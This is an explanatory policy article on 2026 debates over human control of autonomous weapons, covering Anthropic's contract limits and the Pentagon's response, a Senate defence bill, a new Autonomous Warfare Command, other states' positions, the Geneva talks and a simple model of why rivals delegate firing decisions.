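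In a public statement in late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons mainly by arguing that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said around the same time that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but he objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. The official who later spoke to NOTUS likewise said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

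If the two sides meant what they said in 2026, they agreed more about what to build than about who should decide when a model is ready. Anthropic had a strong claim to be heard on reliability, because a developer usually knows more about a model's weaknesses than its customers do. Its claim to decide which risks are worth taking in a particular battle was weaker, since that also depends on the enemy, the surroundings and the alternatives.

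A limit written into a contract is much less dangerous to a commander than a hidden off switch. Planners who know before a war that they can't use a model for some task can buy another one or keep people in that role, but they may have no replacement ready if the supplier withdraws the model during the war. Preventing a wartime withdrawal doesn't require every supplier to accept every lawful use, though a military with only one good supplier might reasonably worry about both withdrawal and contract limits.

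American forces already relied on Claude, which reportedly helped them orchestrate attacks on the first day of the war with Iran. NSPM-11 tries to reduce this dependence by bringing in models from several suppliers. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. But when a mission requires such a company, agencies can keep it for up to a year at a time, which suggests that the government expects some suppliers to be hard to replace.

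### The Senate committee's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that came largely from a Democratic bill. Part of it came from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

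The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and that the weapon have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The weapon would also have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

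NOTUS criticises the bill for not defining appropriate human judgment, while the Arms Control Association sees these requirements as an attempt to define it. The requirements mostly cover the equipment an operator must have, with less on which decisions the operator must make. A crew could have all of these controls and still be too busy to use them.

The requirement for manual control would be the hardest to meet under jamming. A preset time limit might count as a way to end an attack, but it doesn't let anyone take over. A strict reading of the provision could rule out a munition like the Harpy, which the 2023 directive would allow after senior review. Congress could avoid this by requiring manual control only while a link is available, or by specifying which preset limits can substitute for it.

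Records of target selection would help commanders find out why an attack went wrong. The records could also help an enemy who recovered a drone. Ukrainian experts, for example, read the target list on the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would reduce that risk. A drone could also transmit its record before impact, but this requires a communications link and may reveal the drone's position.

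Collecting reports of near misses may be more valuable than it sounds. Before Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, there were only anecdotal reports of close calls from the previous war. If units reported every time a drone locked on to a friendly vehicle and someone stopped it, engineers might find a flaw the drones share before it caused mass fratricide. Units would have to trust that they wouldn't be punished for reporting a close call.

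The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If both proposals took effect, the office would probably have to test more slowly or less thoroughly, and either would undermine the case for trusting the weapons.

The committee would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The narrower ban would allow software that helps people assess a warning, so bad advice from software could still influence their decision.

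The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and its provisions would bind the Pentagon only if the final act included them. A law would be harder to change than the directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" with legislation making people central to decisions about force.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

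On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed weapons. The command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep pace with the technology, according to Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Each armed service will set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

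In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

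The approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. This judgment also concerns speed, but the speed of buying and adapting weapons rather than of decisions just before firing. As Vincent quotes it, the mission doesn't address how much control operators should keep.

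The Senate committee proposed a similar command with a broader list of duties, including joint training and developing doctrine. Those duties directly affect control. If Army and Navy drones use incompatible recall signals, for example, a joint commander can't stop them all for a ceasefire. A single command could set one standard for recall and for the limits a drone follows after losing contact.

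The new command might come to see safety reviews as delays, particularly if its leaders are judged by how many drones they field. The current directive offers some protection against this because the officials who conduct the senior review work outside the command. That protection would be weaker if the Pentagon relied heavily on urgent waivers.

### British, Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese positions

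Other governments also endorse some form of human control, but their stated policies differ from one another and sometimes from what their forces do.

| Country | Stated policy | Known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Human involvement suited to the context, through live supervision or limits set beforehand | Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles |
| Ukraine | No fully autonomous final targeting of people | Mostly operator-chosen targets, with at least one reported test of drones that chose their own |
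| Russia | Human control in whatever form each state chooses, with no new treaty | At least some drones without an operator link, apparently choosing among objects of a given type |
| China | A ban on a narrow class of weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop | Little public evidence |

British policy uses both "control" and "oversight". The Cove quotes a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and a 2022 policy paper that refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the 2022 paper, preset operating limits count as one form of control. The British position is close to the American one despite the different wording, and it rests on a similar judgment that a single rule for every weapon would be too slow for some.

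Wording matters more in diplomacy. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement supporting "meaningful human control". Australia did not join them, and The Cove describes the Australian position as permissive in form. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, which leaves members considerable freedom in designing their weapons.

Ukraine has the strongest immediate reason to loosen its rules, because Russia is hunting its drone pilots. Keeping a person responsible for lethal decisions makes military sense while the software has trouble recognizing camouflaged targets, but the pressure to loosen the rules will grow if Russian drones that choose their own targets become more reliable.

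Russia has said at the UN talks that existing law is sufficient and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It therefore accepts the principle of human control but not an outside standard for it. The people who sent the Molniya drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia chose the place and the kind of target, and Russia could argue that this was control. Russia appears to hold this position because it wants to keep its options open, and perhaps because it is confident that it can tolerate mistakes better than its opponents can.

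China's position is less strict than it sounds because it describes the weapons that concern it so narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described them as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want a weapon with all those features. A drone that attacked on its own but obeyed a recall order would apparently fall outside the description. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, and such a drone could count as acceptable.

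The Chinese proposal's judgment about discipline is militarily sound, because a government gains little from a weapon it can't stop. The proposal probably also suits a leadership that wants firm political control over its armed forces. It is much harder to know how Chinese units would use autonomous weapons in a war.

### The Geneva conference

Governments tried to agree on common rules at a week-long review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states had pushed for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

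The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. After overnight talks, the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Campaigners complained that governments had only agreed to keep talking.

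Reports differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, whereas Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both countries. The result makes it difficult to judge, because under the consensus rule, once one government objects, others that dislike a treaty can stay quiet.

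Military powers that resist a treaty want fewer limits on how they use these weapons, and they have reason to doubt that they could detect cheating. As Altmann and Sauer noted, an autonomous weapon may differ from one that waits for approval only in a software setting. A rule about hardware would be easier to check. Investigators could see from wreckage that the drones around Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator. But finding a link on a drone would not prove that anyone used it, and requiring links would ban drones without them, which armies may want where jamming makes links useless.

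Fear of falling behind can lead two governments to delegate firing decisions to their weapons even when both would prefer restraint. Suppose a government would lose 10 units if it waited for approval while its rival's weapons fired freely, nothing if both waited, and 4 units through accidents if it delegated, whatever the rival did. It would do better to delegate if it thought its rival was more than 40 per cent likely to do so. Two governments that put the chance at 30 per cent would both keep approval. If a rumour raised one government's estimate to 50 per cent, it would delegate, and the other would follow once it found out.

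A treaty with credible inspections could lower those estimates. But the reliability that Directive 3000.09 requires could make mutual restraint harder to sustain. If better testing reduced the harm of accidents from 4 to 1, each government would delegate whenever its estimate exceeded 10 per cent.

Governments can also reduce the loss caused by waiting for operator approval. If fibre-optic cables, earlier approval or better displays cut that loss from 10 to 5, and the loss from accidents stayed at 4, a government would keep requiring approval unless it thought the chance of its rival delegating was above 80 per cent. It can make those improvements without the agreement of the other 127 parties to the convention.
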